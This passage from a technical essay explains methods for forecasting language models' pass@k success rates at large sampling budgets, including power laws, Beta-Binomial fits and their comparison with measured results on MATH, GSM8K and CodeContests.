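A narrower forecast needs an assumption about success rates too low for the pool to measure. Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves approximately followed

pass@k ≈ exp(a k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. When pass@k is high, this means that the failure rate falls as a power of k. The formula fitted most of their models and tasks, but it fitted poorly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal proofs. They fitted it to curves that already extended to 10,000 attempts, so a good fit shows that the formula describes the data, not that it can forecast.

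In a simple check on one of their curves, this form extrapolates fairly well. The 8B model solved 66.9% of the MATH problems at k = 16 and 82.9% at k = 100. A curve of this form through those two points has b = −0.42 and predicts 93.1% at k = 1,000 and 97.3% at k = 10,000, compared with measured values of 93.3% and 98.4%. This is only one curve, though, and its first two points are unusually precise because they come from 10,000 attempts per problem.

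The power law is surprising because the failure rate on a single item, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, 2025) attribute it to the mix of easy and hard items. After k samples, the model has probably solved most items with p well above 1/k, while most of those with p well below 1/k remain unsolved. The average failure rate therefore depends on how many items have success rates near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this average falls as k^(−b), now with b positive, if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The converse also holds under mild conditions.

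Under a power law, each halving of the failure rate multiplies the required budget by 2^(1/b), as *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out. For b = 0.42, that is about five times as many attempts. If some items have p = 0, the failure rate never falls below their share of the items.

Some sets of items lack the mix of difficulties that produces a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed jailbreaking, in which repeated attempts try to get a model to answer harmful requests. For Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell faster than any power law, because every request succeeded within the sampling budget and there was no long tail of very hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because benchmark designers choose problems with a spread of difficulty and partly because researchers pay more attention to striking patterns. Neither reason guarantees that the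 pattern will hold on a new benchmark.

Their forecasting method fits a distribution to the items' success rates instead of fitting a line to the curve. Rates between 0 and 1/n cannot be measured from the pool, but the pool shows roughly how many items fall in that range, and the fitted distribution has to put the same share there. On synthetic data with a known power law, this cut the relative error in the exponent about tenfold. But the shape of the distribution between 0 and 1/n is still an assumption.

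### The Beta-Binomial forecast

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticize both approaches. Fitting a line treats the points of a curve as independent and equally precise, but they are neither. The trend in a small pool may also not continue at larger k. For example, if the failure rate is 0.8/k + 0.02/k^0.1, the first term is larger up to about k = 60, and extending it to k = 1,000 predicts a failure rate of 0.08%. The true rate is 1.1%, nearly all of it from the second term. They also found that the earlier distribution-fitting method put too much weight on very hard items, so it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

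Their alternative assumes that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes for each item then follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. The analyst chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most probable and averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. Near zero, a Beta density is proportional to p^(α−1), so this model also implies a power law, with exponent α.

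Kazdan and colleagues combine the Beta-Binomial fit with adaptive sampling, which gives each new attempt to the item with the fewest successes so far, with ties going to the item with the fewest attempts. This would bias the usual pass@k formula, but the Beta-Binomial fit allows for different numbers of attempts per item. Suppose half the items have p = 0.3 and half are impossible. With equal sampling, the fit cannot distinguish impossible items from very hard ones and predicts too high a score. Adaptive sampling soon gives all new attempts to the impossible half, which corrects the forecast much faster. But on real benchmarks, they found it hard to separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from that of the better fit.

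They tested the forecasts on stored results for MATH, CodeContests and AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), using 10,000 attempts per item as the reference. The forecasts extended to k = 10,000 but used at most 10,000 attempts in total, or about 78 per item for 128 items. Their method had the lowest mean squared error for almost every combination of budget and k, and for some models its error was less than a tenth of the other methods' error.

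The line-fitting method often predicted scores above 100%, which the researchers lowered to 100% before calculating its error. The version they describe makes the logarithm of pass@k a straight line in log k, which has no upper limit. Brown and colleagues' formula, however, cannot exceed 100% when a is negative, so these predictions are not evidence against it.

The methods differ mainly in what they assume about the hardest items:

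| Method | Assumption about items too hard for the pool to measure |
|---|---|
| Power-law curve, Brown and colleagues | Failures keep falling at the fitted rate, and no item is impossible |
| Fitted distribution, Schaeffer and colleagues | Their success rates follow the lower tail of a chosen distribution |
| Beta-Binomial, Kazdan and colleagues | One Beta curve describes easy and hard items, and none is impossible |
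| Prior with a group at zero, Verine and colleagues | Some items are impossible, and the rest follow a fitted distribution |
| Range of possible values, Singh and Singh | None, beyond independent attempts with a fixed success rate |

### How the forecasts compare with measurements

Singh and Singh tested the Beta-Binomial model on the same four sets of results. They fitted it to the exact distribution of counts for 64 attempts per item and forecast the failure rate at k = 1,000.

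| Benchmark and model | Forecast failure rate | Estimate from 10,000 attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 6.6% (6.0% to 7.1%) |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 4.3% | 3.0% (2.7% to 3.4%) |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.001% | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 72.3% | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) |

All four forecasts fall outside the intervals, but none misses by more than about 4 percentage points, even though k is almost 16 times n. That may be accurate enough for comparing models with very different scores, but not for estimating rare failures. On GSM8K, the forecast failure rate is too low by a factor of about 200, because the many easy items determine the shape of the Beta curve, which then assigns almost no probability to items as hard as the single hard one.

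The reference values are somewhat uncertain even with 10,000 attempts. On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 items had no successes. Treating them as impossible gives a failure rate of 71.3%, but the estimates in this table give them a small chance of success.

Forecasting the difference between two models is harder because the difference may be tiny. Yang trained five versions of a small mathematics model, four with reinforcement learning and one on worked solutions. Yang then fitted a flexible statistical model to 256 attempts per problem and used it to predict how far each version would lead or trail the original at budgets up to k = 4,096. Yang recorded the fitted models before drawing the additional attempts.

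All 45 measured differences fell within the 90% prediction intervals. But at k = 4,096 those intervals were about 6 percentage points wide, and the measured differences were all below 1 point. The version trained on worked solutions was forecast to be 0.3 points behind the original but was 0.8 points ahead. One of the reinforcement-learning versions was forecast to be 1.2 points ahead of the original but was 0.3 points behind.

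An item with a success probability of p = 0.001 per attempt fails all 256 attempts 77% of the time, and one with p = 0.00001 does so 99.7% of the time. Both usually look impossible, but the first has a 98% chance of at least one success in 4,096 attempts, while the second has only a 4% chance.

Measuring the large budget directly can take fewer attempts than expected, because easy problems need few. After 256 attempts at each of 3,000 problems, Yang drew 4,096 new ones only for the 700 problems on which at least one model had succeeded eight times or fewer. This took about 3.6 million attempts per model instead of 12.3 million. The other problems were so likely to be solved at larger budgets that ignoring their differences added an error of less than 0.002 percentage points. The unbiased formula still applied to the 4,096 attempts because they were new and their number was fixed in advance.
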